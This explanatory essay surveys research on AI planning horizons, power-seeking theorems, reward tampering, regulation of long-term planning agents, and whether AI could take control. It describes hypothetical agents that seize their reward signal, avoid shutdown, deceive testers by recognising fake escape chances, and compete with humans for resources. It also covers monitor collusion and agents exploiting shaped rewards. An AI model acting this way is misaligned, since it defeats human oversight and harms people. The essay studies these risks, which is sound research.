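Consider an agent that can earn a reward of 1 at every step without end. Alternatively, it can spend n steps earning nothing while it gathers resources, and then earn R at every step. With discount factor γ, the first plan is worth 1/(1−γ). The second is worth γⁿR/(1−γ), because the income starts n steps late. The agent therefore invests only if

γⁿ × R > 1

If the investment takes 100 steps and multiplies income by ten, the agent invests when γ is above about 0.977. At γ = 0.99, the investment is worth 3.7 times the income the agent would give up. At γ = 0.95, it is worth only 6% of that income, and the agent would decline unless the investment multiplied income by at least about 169.

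If a stronger agent can gather the same resources in 10 steps, the threshold falls to about 0.79, so an agent with γ = 0.95 invests too. Whether a horizon is long enough to be dangerous therefore depends on how long the agent takes to gain power. For a tenfold gain, an agent with γ = 0.95 will wait up to 44 steps and an agent with γ = 0.99 up to 229.

If a step is a fixed amount of outside time, such as an hour, greater speed has the same effect as greater strength. If each action counts as a step, a faster agent still needs 100 steps, so its decision doesn't change.

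The example also assumes that the investment always succeeds. If failure leaves the agent with nothing, investing is worthwhile only when γⁿ × R times the chance of success is greater than 1. An agent with γ = 0.99 then needs a chance above 27% to start the 100-step investment, and even an agent that hardly discounts needs more than 10%. A patient agent therefore has no reason to attempt a takeover that will almost certainly fail, unless it has little to lose.

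### What optimal agents tend to do

An agent that earns more with more resources will obviously want them. A much broader claim is that power is useful for most goals, so that agents with very different aims would all seek it. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved versions of this claim for Markov decision processes, the step-by-step environments of reinforcement learning. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

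power of state s = (1−γ)/γ × average of (V*(s) − R(s))

Here V*(s) is the largest total discounted reward that an agent could collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for starting in s, which the agent can't influence. The average is over many possible reward functions. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

In one of their examples, every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. Another agent can stay where it is or visit a neighbouring state, from which it must return at once. When only the next reward counts, its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. As γ approaches 1, its power falls towards 7/12, because it can collect the neighbouring state's reward only every other step. The power a position gives therefore depends on the horizon.

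Turner and colleagues define "most goals" by taking a reward function and considering every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. One action tends to be optimal over another if at least as many of these versions favour it as favour the other. They prove that keeping options open tends to be optimal at every value of γ, but only in environments with symmetries that they describe as hard to satisfy. Roughly, the options available after one action must include a copy of all those available after the other.

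Their more widely applicable theorem covers only agents that maximize average reward over the long run (γ = 1). Such agents tend to end up where more long-run possibilities are available. Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, so these agents tend to avoid it.

A longer horizon can make shutdown less likely to be an agent's best choice, as an invented example shows. An agent must choose between shutdown and a corridor that leads to three rooms, and it can stay in any room for good. All rewards are independent random draws from the same distribution. An agent with γ = 0 compares shutdown with the corridor, so shutdown is the better choice half the time. An agent concerned only with the long run compares shutdown with the best of the three rooms, so shutdown is the best choice a quarter of the time. With 999 rooms, it would be the best choice once in a thousand times. Turner and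 colleagues make the same point with Pac-Man, in which dying leads to one "game over" screen and staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open.

Real agents usually fall between these extremes, where the theorems give less guidance. An action that gains more power than another at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1, but the proof doesn't show how close γ must be. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. A low γ doesn't rule out power-seeking. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, describes an environment in which one action gains more power over the short term and another gains more over the long term. Greedy agents might therefore tend to gather short-term power.

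### Doubts about the theorems

Even an optimal agent may have no use for more power. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which the action that leads to more power is best for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions, because it is a detour for the rest. They also acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal and that designers don't choose rewards at random. They have no formal account of when an agent that seeks power would take it from others.

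Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes two philosophers who think the theorems support even less. David Thorstad examined the formal arguments from reinforcement learning and concluded that they don't strongly support worries about catastrophe. Gallow accepts that some goals are useful for almost any purpose but doubts that power is one of them.

Tarsney offers a partial defence in a more general setting, where an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events and cares only about the final outcome. If one position offers everything that another offers and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose the first. But most real choices open some options and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose.

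The proof uses a choice between two positions, each with ten possible outcomes. The first lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of one outcome of its choice to 1/4, while each of the others has a chance of 1/12. An agent that likes every outcome but one prefers the first position, which guarantees an outcome it likes. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 1/4 chance instead of 1/9, so neither position is more powerful for both agents.

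This objection is weaker if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would serve almost any goal. Tarsney expects the theory to predict less in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power and pursuing it is risky. That seems right, and it means the danger depends on an agent's capabilities and surroundings as well as its horizon. Tarsney's setting has no discount factor, so we can't use it to determine how patient an agent would have to be.

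### Taking control of the reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) gives a separate argument for why an agent might turn against the people who supervise it. The agent learns its goal from the rewards it receives. Cohen and Hutter retell the paper's main thought experiment in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation. A magic box displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward.

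The agent's past rewards fit two hypotheses equally well: reward matches the number on the box, or it matches the number the camera records. A rational agent would test them if doing so took little effort, for instance by holding a different number on paper in front of the camera. Its reward would match the number on the paper, which would refute the first hypothesis. From then on, the agent would try to make the camera record a 1, regardless of the effect on the world.

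The agent would also try to keep things that way. People might move the camera or switch the agent off, and an asteroid might hit it. The agent could always use more energy to make such events a little less likely, so Cohen and Hutter conclude that it would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth and, if it won, leave them none to live on.

The horizon determines how much that protection is worth to the agent. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step, and at each step there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that people will end its rewards for good. At γ = 0.95, this threat lowers the value of its future rewards from 20 to about 19.96, so the agent wouldn't give up one step's reward to remove the threat. At γ = 0.9999, the threat lowers the value from 10,000 to about 5,000, so the agent would go without reward for up to about 6,900 steps to be safe from the threat afterwards.

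In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen listed the argument's assumptions about the agent:

- It forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do.
- It gathers information whenever the information is worth more than it costs.
- It doesn't rule out in advance that interfering with its own reward signal would bring high reward.
- It can experiment with that signal at little cost.

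A takeover must also be possible, and the agent must be capable enough to beat the people who resist it.

Critics mostly dispute whether such an agent would want reward at all. A commenter on Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* pointed out that a monk may know that narcotics would feel more rewarding than meditation and still refuse them, because taking them would change the monk's goals. Cohen considers a similar objection in the essay and concedes that a chess program can collect as much reward as possible just by trying to win. But an agent that must master a series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each, has to work out what produces reward and then pursue it. Cohen argues that once the agent had learned that this works, it would try the same approach elsewhere.

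The video-game example shows convincingly that a versatile agent must be able to pursue an unfamiliar reward. But the agent may do so only when someone gives it a game, much as people do. Experiments are needed to determine whether training produces an agent that seeks reward everywhere. Cohen was confident enough in the argument to put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 39% or more, using figures meant to favour survival. Of the 61 percentage points for survival, 48 came from the chance that governments or other groups would stop such systems, and only 10 from the chance that every dangerous system would happen to violate an assumption of the argument.

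In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen said that nobody knows how to turn a sentence like "make the world better" into a procedure for choosing actions. This was his objection to the obvious remedy of telling the agent in plain words what people want. His objection is less persuasive for agents built from language models, which accept instructions in ordinary language. Tarsney cites Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who argue that such agents are easier to align than reinforcement learners. Still, understanding an instruction doesn't guarantee that a system will adopt it as its goal.

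### Agents that nobody can safely test

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Russell and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) extends the argument beyond reward to long-term planning agents, which are algorithms designed to make plans and to prefer those they expect to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon. Cohen and colleagues are most concerned about agents that do this far more effectively than people.

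The argument starts with an agent whose objective is to maximize reward. If people may at some point withhold the reward, the agent can expect more of it by removing them from the process, so it has a strong incentive to do so if it gets the opportunity. An agent with some other long-term goal has a similar incentive, because people who can correct it or switch it off can prevent it from reaching that goal. Deceiving them may be the easiest way to avoid interference.

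Testing can't settle whether a very capable agent would act on this incentive. If testers give the agent a real chance to escape control, it may escape, but if the chance is fake, it may recognise the test and behave well so that they deploy it. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that fake chances could work for years, through hundreds of papers, and then fail with the first agents able to recognise them.

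This problem also depends on the horizon, because an agent that cares about nothing after a test has no reason to behave well in it in order to misbehave later. Cohen has therefore proposed a myopic agent that works with one person in a sealed room and cares only about rewards it receives before the door opens. However, researchers dispute whether short training episodes reliably keep a system's goals short-term.

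Cohen, Kolt and colleagues conclude that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. Their proposal includes mandatory reporting and controls on production. Cohen accepts that some of these agents would be harmless or even "magnificent", but says nobody knows how to make one that would stay under human control if it were able to escape. Cohen would relax the ban once researchers can show that a design is safe.

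The case for a ban is strongest if the agent has a distant goal, can tell a test from real use, and has a realistic chance of taking control. The article gives reasons to expect the incentive, but it is uncertain how often trained systems would act on it. Its proposal is a precaution against a failure that might be impossible to undo. People who doubt that planning far ahead is much of an advantage will also doubt that the ban targets the right systems.

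Another response is to build capable systems that don't pursue goals of their own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a "Scientist AI" that forms hypotheses about the world and estimates the probability of answers to questions, but has no lasting goals that could drive long-term plans. The research organisation LawZero reports in *The Scientist AI* that it is building such a system. One reader of the proposal objected that a predictor may differ from an agent only in whether people treat its outputs as classifications or as actions.

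### Where the law could draw a line

A ban has to specify which systems it covers. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues would treat a system as dangerously capable if its developer trained it with enough resources that it might have dangerous abilities. In the interview, Cohen suggested listing those abilities and estimating how much computation and what kind of training could produce them. Cohen called computation a crude measure and expected the rules to also cover some harmless systems. Systems that only imitate people would be exempt, which leaves open how to treat chatbots, which Cohen described as an "unholy hybrid" of imitation and reinforcement learning.

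Osogami (2025) argues in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* that limits on training computation miss agents that gain much of their ability by reasoning and searching while they run. The computation used at that stage is also hard to measure, because agents can store results and reuse them later, several copies can work in parallel, and an agent that keeps learning has no clear boundary between training and use.

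Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human intervention. Regulators would allow sequences of T actions once they had enough evidence that all sequences of T−1 actions carry very low risk. Developers would submit a list of permitted actions, a proposed limit and their safety evidence. The count could include only actions that affect the outside world, leaving out internal steps such as writing a single token. An agent that reached its limit could continue only under human supervision, and would otherwise have to stop.

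The advantage of this rule is that inspectors can count actions more easily than they can discover a system's goals. Osogami says the slow expansion of autonomy is deliberate. But the evidence for each extension comes from watching agents behave well, and Cohen, Kolt and colleagues distrust that kind of evidence. Osogami notes that an agent could behave harmlessly until a set date, and a record of safe shorter sequences wouldn't reveal such a plan. Osogami also has no solution for agents that each stay within their own limit but happen to work together without communicating.

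Counting actions doesn't measure the planning horizon either. An agent could pursue a ten-year goal in short bursts, with a person approving each one, while another could make a thousand aimless web searches. Developers can also change the count by redefining an action. Running a program that sends a thousand messages could count as one action or a thousand.

A legal limit on the horizon itself would be harder to write. The definition of a long-term planning agent doesn't specify how long "long" is, and a discount factor can't be converted into hours unless the length of a step is known. Regulators could require developers to report that length, but the discount factor used in training may not match how far ahead the finished system's goals extend.

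Any fixed limit would also become less effective as agents improved. In the earlier example, a cap of 0.95 on γ would deter an agent from the 100-step investment, and a limit of 50 consecutive actions would interrupt it. Neither limit would stop an agent that could gain the same power in 10 steps.

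## The view that strength in short tasks matters more than planning far ahead

An agent that can gain power in 10 steps needs little patience, so its strength may matter more than how far ahead it plans. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman expect AI to surpass people at tasks such as programming, design and hacking, but they think superior intelligence gives much less of an advantage in strategies that run for years. They conclude that AI is unlikely to take control from humanity. Others agree that AI is strongest at short tasks but find this worrying, because a system could do great harm without planning far ahead.

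### Two hypotheses about losing control

Barak and Edelman call a goal long-term if it needs planning comparable to taking over the world in time, complexity and the number of people involved. Winning a chess game, designing a bridge and choosing stocks for next week's return are short-term goals in this sense. Engineers can test a bridge design before construction, but nobody can judge a ten-year company strategy with confidence until the company has tried it. Systems with short-term goals can still act in the world, for instance by driving cars or trading shares.

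In Barak and Edelman's account, humanity loses control to AI only if two hypotheses are both true:

- A powerful AI with long-term goals will exist.
- In several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful.

Proponents of this view are willing to assume that someone will build an AI that can carry out plans lasting years, but they mainly dispute that such systems will be the only powerful ones. A hostile AI would have to defeat future people, who will have AI systems for programming, engineering and security. If those systems match the hostile AI at short tasks, it can win only through better strategy.

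Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the human executive can follow the reasoning and check later whether the share rose. An AI chief executive might choose a strategy that works only if the firm sticks with it, and whose individual steps make no measurable progress. The firm's board would have to trust the AI blindly. Barak and Edelman compare such a strategy to a queen sacrifice that a chess program can justify only with an enormous tree of moves and replies. They see little or no evidence that such strategies work outside games, because the real world is too unpredictable.

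Chess is a bad precedent for the human-led firm. Barak and Edelman note that teams of people and programs used to beat programs playing alone. There seem to have been no major tournaments for such teams since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human no longer adds anything. So their case depends on business and politics being much harder to predict than chess. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *AI will change the world but won't take it over* suggested that the human-led side would also have the advantage of being trusted more by other people.

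The argument also depends on short-term systems being as capable as long-term ones. Barak and Edelman suggest that researchers may be able to extract the useful parts of a long-term system without its goals. They point out that ideas from AlphaZero helped to improve Stockfish, a chess program built differently, which then beat programs trained in AlphaZero's way. Checking an answer is also usually easier than finding it, so people could use solutions they could never have found. Another LessWrong commenter replied that people often can't get ChatGPT to do what they want, which makes it a less useful ally. A long-term AI might have the same difficulty with its own tools, but it might be better at directing them.

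An AI might try to break the tie by improving its own code. Barak and Edelman doubt that it could do so without limit, because fixed "scaling laws" may relate performance to data and computation. If hardware matters far more than algorithms, an AI would improve itself mainly by acquiring hardware. That would slow the AI down, but it would also give it another reason to gather resources.

### Weather forecasts and Swedish executives

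Weather forecasts have become much more accurate, but their accuracy still falls sharply the further ahead they are made. Detailed numerical models are most useful from days to weeks ahead. Beyond that, their predictions drift towards the seasonal average, which anyone can look up. Barak and Edelman expect the same pattern in other complex systems, where skill would help a great deal over medium time spans, but beyond those even the best forecaster would do no better than a simple rule.

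Barak and Edelman's evidence about people comes from research by Dal Bó and colleagues on Swedish men who had taken the army's entrance tests. The table shows some of the occupations that Barak and Edelman list.

| Occupation | Average cognitive score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
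| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

The executives earned three times as much as the doctors but scored lower. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean. The army's scale stops at 9, which is two standard deviations above the mean, so no occupation could average that high. But the executives averaged only 6.7, well below 9, so they clearly didn't all come from the very top.

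This doesn't show that more intelligence would be of little use to an executive. As a LessWrong commenter pointed out, if any other quality matters too, selecting for it lowers the average intelligence of the people selected. Suppose success depends equally on 16 unrelated traits, and companies pick the best person in a thousand by the total. Those picked will average about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean on each trait, almost exactly the average intelligence score for heads of large firms. Yet in this example each extra point of intelligence is worth as much as the one before. To match a typical executive, someone average in the other 15 traits would need an intelligence score 13 or 14 standard deviations above the mean, which no human has but a machine might.

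Barak and Edelman argue in defence that companies paying such high salaries would hire cleverer executives if cleverness helped. The example also answers this defence, because the companies in it already hire the best people they can find.

The division of occupations is also doubtful. A reader of the essay objected that scientists often work on long programmes, while many companies concentrate on the next quarter and many politicians on the next election. The reader's example was Hamilton's outline of a proof of the three-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which was not obviously useful until Perelman completed it. If doctors and scientists also need long-range judgement, their higher scores are evidence against the claim that such judgement takes less intelligence.

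### How far chaos limits a forecast

The weather is better evidence because there is a mathematical reason why forecasts fail. In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the present grow exponentially. A forecast therefore stays useful for roughly

doubling time × log₂ (largest tolerable error ÷ initial error)

If errors double every two days and a forecast is useful until its initial error has grown a thousandfold, the forecast lasts about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Measurements a thousand times more accurate allow only ten more doublings, or about 20 more days. A forecast for a whole year would need an initial error about 10⁵⁵ times smaller than the largest tolerable error. A more intelligent forecaster might build better instruments, but even extraordinary improvements would extend the forecast by only a few weeks.

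The formula gives no general limit on planning, because the doubling time differs from system to system. If errors in predicting a company's market doubled every two years instead of every two days, the same forecast would last 20 years. Barak and Edelman give no doubling time for companies or governments. They say they use "chaotic" loosely, for systems in which small differences at the start have large effects later.

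Vanessa Kosoy called the argument a misuse of chaos theory in a comment on LessWrong. Chaos can erase all information about the starting point if a system stays within fixed bounds, as the weather does. Wealth and technology are far from any such bounds, and both have been growing for a long time without settling down. Barak and Edelman replied that a simple rule captures the predictable trend well enough, and that no amount of skill can predict the noise around it. That is a reasonable answer about forecasting, but an agent that can act on the world doesn't have to forecast everything it will meet.

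### Steering with feedback

A driver can reach an airport without predicting the traffic, by watching the road and correcting course. The same method works in a chaotic system. Take the system whose errors double every two days, and suppose that once a day a controller measures its drift from a chosen path, to within one unit, and cancels the measured drift. At most one unit remains, which grows to about 1.4 units by the next correction. The drift never exceeds that, however long the controller runs. Without corrections, an error of one unit would pass 1,000 within 20 days.

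The controller needs accurate measurements and enough force to make each correction, and no one has that kind of control over a national economy. Still, the example shows that pursuing a distant goal doesn't require a long forecast. An AI could pursue a goal ten years away while predicting only the next few days in detail.

Some plans also need very little forecasting because they are useful in many different futures. Suppose there are ten equally likely futures, and a specialised preparation is worth 10 in one of them and nothing in the others, while a stock of money is worth 5 in all of them. A planner who can't tell which future is coming expects 1 from the preparation and 5 from the money. The preparation is better only if the planner is more than 50% sure of the future it suits. So unpredictability can make gathering resources more attractive.

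*Against long term thinking*, an essay that draws a lesson from the board game kalah, argues against planning far beyond the point at which control is decided. The essay expects strong AI to settle who controls the world within a few decades. If so, an agent that cares about the year 3000 needs a good plan only for those decades.

Even so, a long-term AI might not win, because the human-led firm can also use feedback and gather resources. But this makes the speed of correction more important. In the example above, the drift reaches about 11 units if a controller corrects it weekly, eight times as much as if it is corrected daily. A human executive who must approve every correction could therefore lose to an AI that makes corrections immediately, even if both can plan equally far ahead. The executive could let the AI advisers act without approval, but it is then unclear when a human with an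 AI adviser becomes an AI with a human attached, a question one LessWrong commenter raised.

### What has changed since 2022

Barak and Edelman's remarks on reinforcement learning are the most dated part of the essay. They wrote that it had achieved very little outside games and other simple settings, and that most of the exciting advances in deep learning came from other methods. Developers have since used it to train language models that reason through mathematics problems and agents that write software. The reward often depends on whether the final answer is correct or the finished program passes its tests.

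Barak and Edelman also warned that the training signal may shrink exponentially with the number of steps before a reward. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, an agent completes a 100-step task in only 0.6% of attempts and has almost no successes to learn from. The arithmetic is right, but the chance of a dead end can fall. At 1% a step, the agent completes the task in 37% of attempts. At 0.1%, it completes a 1,000-step task just as often. A model that has already learned from huge amounts of text makes fewer fatal mistakes, and a coding agent can often undo the mistakes it makes. Barak and Edelman added that a learner in the real world can't return to an earlier position and try another move, as AlphaZero could. Developers can do this with software by restoring a test environment and trying again.

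Their prediction that powerful systems would come from training on short-term objectives has held up better. Their definition of a short-term goal still covers an agent that takes hundreds of steps to write a program, because the tests check a single piece of work. However, rewards now cover longer stretches of behaviour than in their standard example, a model that predicts one fragment of text at a time.

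Barak, who now works on alignment at OpenAI and teaches at Harvard, has kept much of this outlook while expecting rapid progress. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he predicted that AI would reach "AGI level" in technical ability, meaning broadly human-level intelligence, within two to four years. He still held that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. He also wanted developers to devote a fixed and sufficiently high share of computing power to safety research, monitoring and other safeguards, rather than rely on a future AI scientist to solve the problem.

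In later comments online, Barak argues that current models basically do the task they receive and have no agenda of their own. Developers regularly have one copy of a model monitor another, although a professor wouldn't ask one twin to supervise the other's exam. Barak says this works because the copies don't collude. He says this could change if models started to show the same persistent long-term goals in every role, or if developers replaced many separate agents with a single system that talks to everyone and keeps the full context. Neither change would require models to be better than people at long-range forecasting, so his confidence now rests partly on how models behave and how companies deploy them, as well as on the limits of prediction.

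### Danger without a distant plan

A system that can win quickly doesn't need an advantage in long-range strategy. One LessWrong commenter argued that a superintelligence without that advantage would make short, simple plans that relied on its superior engineering.

Recent tests of hacking ability show how fast strength in one kind of task can grow. AISI first built a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, with 32 steps that it estimated would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had become the first to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. AISI then spent five months creating Zero Energy, a much harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

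Two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, without human help, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
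|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |

The conditions favoured the models. AISI tested them with their cyber safeguards off, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the simulation and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The results show that, under these conditions, the models can complete a difficult attack on their own, which is dangerous if someone removes the safeguards or a model acts against its operators. They are not evidence that a member of the public could use the released version to break into a real company.

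The test shows less about planning horizon. The testers supplied the goal, which ended with the run, so the models needed no aims beyond the run to succeed. By Barak and Edelman's definition, this is a short-term task, and in 2022 they already expected AI to surpass people at hacking. But working for hours towards one objective requires connecting many steps, and the test didn't measure how far ahead the models planned. They may have planned the whole attack in advance or chosen each step after seeing the result of the last.

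Greater reliability at single steps could explain much of the progress without any increase in foresight. If the 32 steps of the earlier test were equally hard and independent, a 30% chance of finishing would mean a success rate of about 96.3% at each step. Raising that rate to 99% would raise the chance of finishing to 72%. Real steps differ in difficulty, but small gains in short tasks can still produce large gains in long ones. Skill at short tasks and the ability to sustain long ones may also be hard to separate in practice. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees hacking skill increasingly emerging as a by-product of general improvements in areas such as autonomy and programming.

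Barak and Edelman would answer that defenders can use the same skills. They suggest that short-term AI could help people build many more systems with mathematically proven security, which would also protect against human attackers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a similar argument in September 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026). He called the need for defences against other AI the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, but warned that it must not become an excuse for recklessness.

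This defence works only if people install the protections in time. Barak's own *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* gives a discouraging example. Researchers knew in 1996 that MD5, a method for producing digital fingerprints of data, had weaknesses. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, and many systems were still using MD5 in 2020. AI may speed up finding and writing a repair, but organisations also have to test it, approve it and replace old equipment. An attacker that needs 15 hours can strike long before they finish, even if it has no plans for the following year.

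## The view that short-sighted steps can reach distant outcomes

A system that chooses one step at a time, as the models in the hacking test may have done, can still reach a distant goal if the signal that guides each step already contains information about the future. An outside process may also select short-sighted systems that happen to do well over longer periods. And short-sighted actors can change the conditions for whoever acts next, as companies in a market do, so that small changes add up to an outcome nobody intended.

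### A signal that contains the future

The Bellman equation, which underlies most of reinforcement learning, explains why a golfer who knows the value of every position needs to think only one stroke ahead:

V*(s) = the maximum over actions of the expected value of R + γV*(s′)

As before, V*(s) is the largest total discounted reward available from state s, R is the next reward, and s′ is the next state. The right-hand side contains only one step, but V*(s′) already includes the largest total discounted reward available after that step. An agent that knows V* can therefore act optimally by choosing the action with the largest R + γV*(s′).

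Take an invented corridor of six cells, with the agent in cell 1 and γ = 0.9. At each step the agent can stay where it is for free or move to a neighbouring cell at a cost of 1. The exception is the move into cell 6, which pays 20 and ends the task. An agent that compares only immediate rewards never leaves cell 1, because staying pays 0 and moving pays −1. An agent that adds the discounted value of the next cell walks all the way to the prize, since moving right always scores higher than staying:

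| Cell | Score for staying | Score for moving right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 10.7 | 11.9 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 14.3 |
| 4 | 15.3 | 17.0 |
| 5 | 18.0 | 20.0 |

Someone has to calculate the values before the agent moves, and the looking ahead happens during that calculation. One way is to set every cell's value to 0 and apply the Bellman equation repeatedly. The first round gives cell 5 its value of 20, the second gives cell 4 its value of 17, and the prize first affects cell 1 in the fifth round. In a longer corridor with the same prize and penalties for moving, the agent would set out for a prize 11 moves away but not for one 12 moves away, because the discounted prize would no longer outweigh the penalties.

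Real learners seldom know V*, so they have to use an estimate. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, show how good the estimate must be, using the example of a ten-cell corridor with a small reward nearby on the left and a penalty followed by a reward on the right. At γ = 0.9 the best policy is always to go right. When they halve the discount factor to make learning easier, the agent goes left. It goes right again if they add to each reward a share of the next state's estimated value, even when the estimates come from an agent that moves at random. Estimates from the short-sighted agent don't help at the same discount factor, although that agent earns more from the starting cell than the random one does. The random agent's values are far too low, but they rise and fall in the same places as V*, and an agent that looks one step ahead only needs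 to know in which direction the value increases.

Engineers want such shortcuts because problems with long horizons take a lot of experience to learn. Cheng and colleagues note that the experience a learner needs grows at least with the square of the horizon, and that OpenAI Five, a system that learned a team video game, trained on episodes averaging about 20,000 steps. Their method starts with a short horizon and relies heavily on the guess. As the learner gains experience, the method lengthens the horizon and phases out the guess, which limits the damage a bad guess can do.

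### Reward shaping

Designers often put long-range information into the reward by rewarding a learner for apparent progress, but this can go badly wrong. Toryn Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) quote two researchers who rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but didn't penalise it for driving away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

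Klassen illustrates the problem with an example in which an agent loses 1 point for every move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. The designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back loses 1, so each round trip earns 1. Without discounting, an agent that goes back and forth forever earns more than one that reaches the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids the trap. The designer gives every state a number Φ, called its potential, and pays the agent for changes in potential:

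bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential Φ rises by 3 with each move towards the goal and there is no discounting, the agent gains 3 by moving forward and loses 3 by moving back, so going in circles gains it nothing. With discounting, the intermediate terms still cancel. Every route from the same start collects the same total bonus, −Φ(start), apart from any potential left at the end, so the bonus can't change which route is best. Ng and colleagues proved that the best policies remain the best for any choice of Φ. They also proved that no other kind of change, apart from rescaling the original rewards, guarantees this unless the designer knows more about the environment.

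An ideal potential would be V*. In the six-cell corridor, every move to the right would then have a total reward of exactly 0, and every other action a negative one (−0.97 for staying in cell 1), so even an agent with γ = 0 would walk to the prize. The theorem doesn't guarantee this in general, because it covers agents that keep the original discount factor. Those agents would eventually ignore a misleading potential, but a myopic agent would walk to cell 3 and stop if the designer gave that cell a high enough potential.

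### Selection among short-sighted systems

Natural selection favours whatever reproduces now, but it can produce traits that become useful later. In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) made populations of bacteria switch repeatedly between two states. According to ESPCI Paris' *When Evolution Learns to Evolve*, each cycle began with a genotype in one state. Its descendants had to produce a mutant in the other state and then a mutant that switched back, and lineages that failed went extinct.

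Some lineages of bacteria evolved a stretch of DNA that mutated up to 10,000 times faster than in their ancestors, which let them switch quickly back and forth between two states. In Max Planck Society's *Adaptation with foresight*, Rainey says that evolution can in this way gain what looks like foresight. But the bacteria had met the same two states repeatedly, so selection prepared them for that recurring change and not for a new one. *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* notes that biologists still debate how far selection improves the process of evolution itself.

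Something similar can happen in machine learning. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked whether a learner meant to maximize only its present reward might start acting to increase future rewards. They were worried about systems such as news recommenders, which can become more accurate by predicting users better or by making users more predictable. A myopic system has no reason to make users more predictable, because doing so improves its accuracy only later.

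Their main test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. The rewards are:

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by half a point and lowers the next one by a full point. An agent that always cooperates receives 0 per step, while one that always defects receives −½. An agent should cooperate only if its discount factor, γ, is above one half. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so a properly myopic learner defects.

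Ordinary learning algorithms did defect. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At the end of each interval, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly varies the learning settings. The learners still had γ = 0 and the same rewards, but with large populations and short intervals they often learned to cooperate. The procedure ranked learners by their reward on the last step of the interval. A learner that had cooperated for two steps scored 0 on that step, and one that had defected for two steps scored −½, so the cooperator was more likely to be copied.

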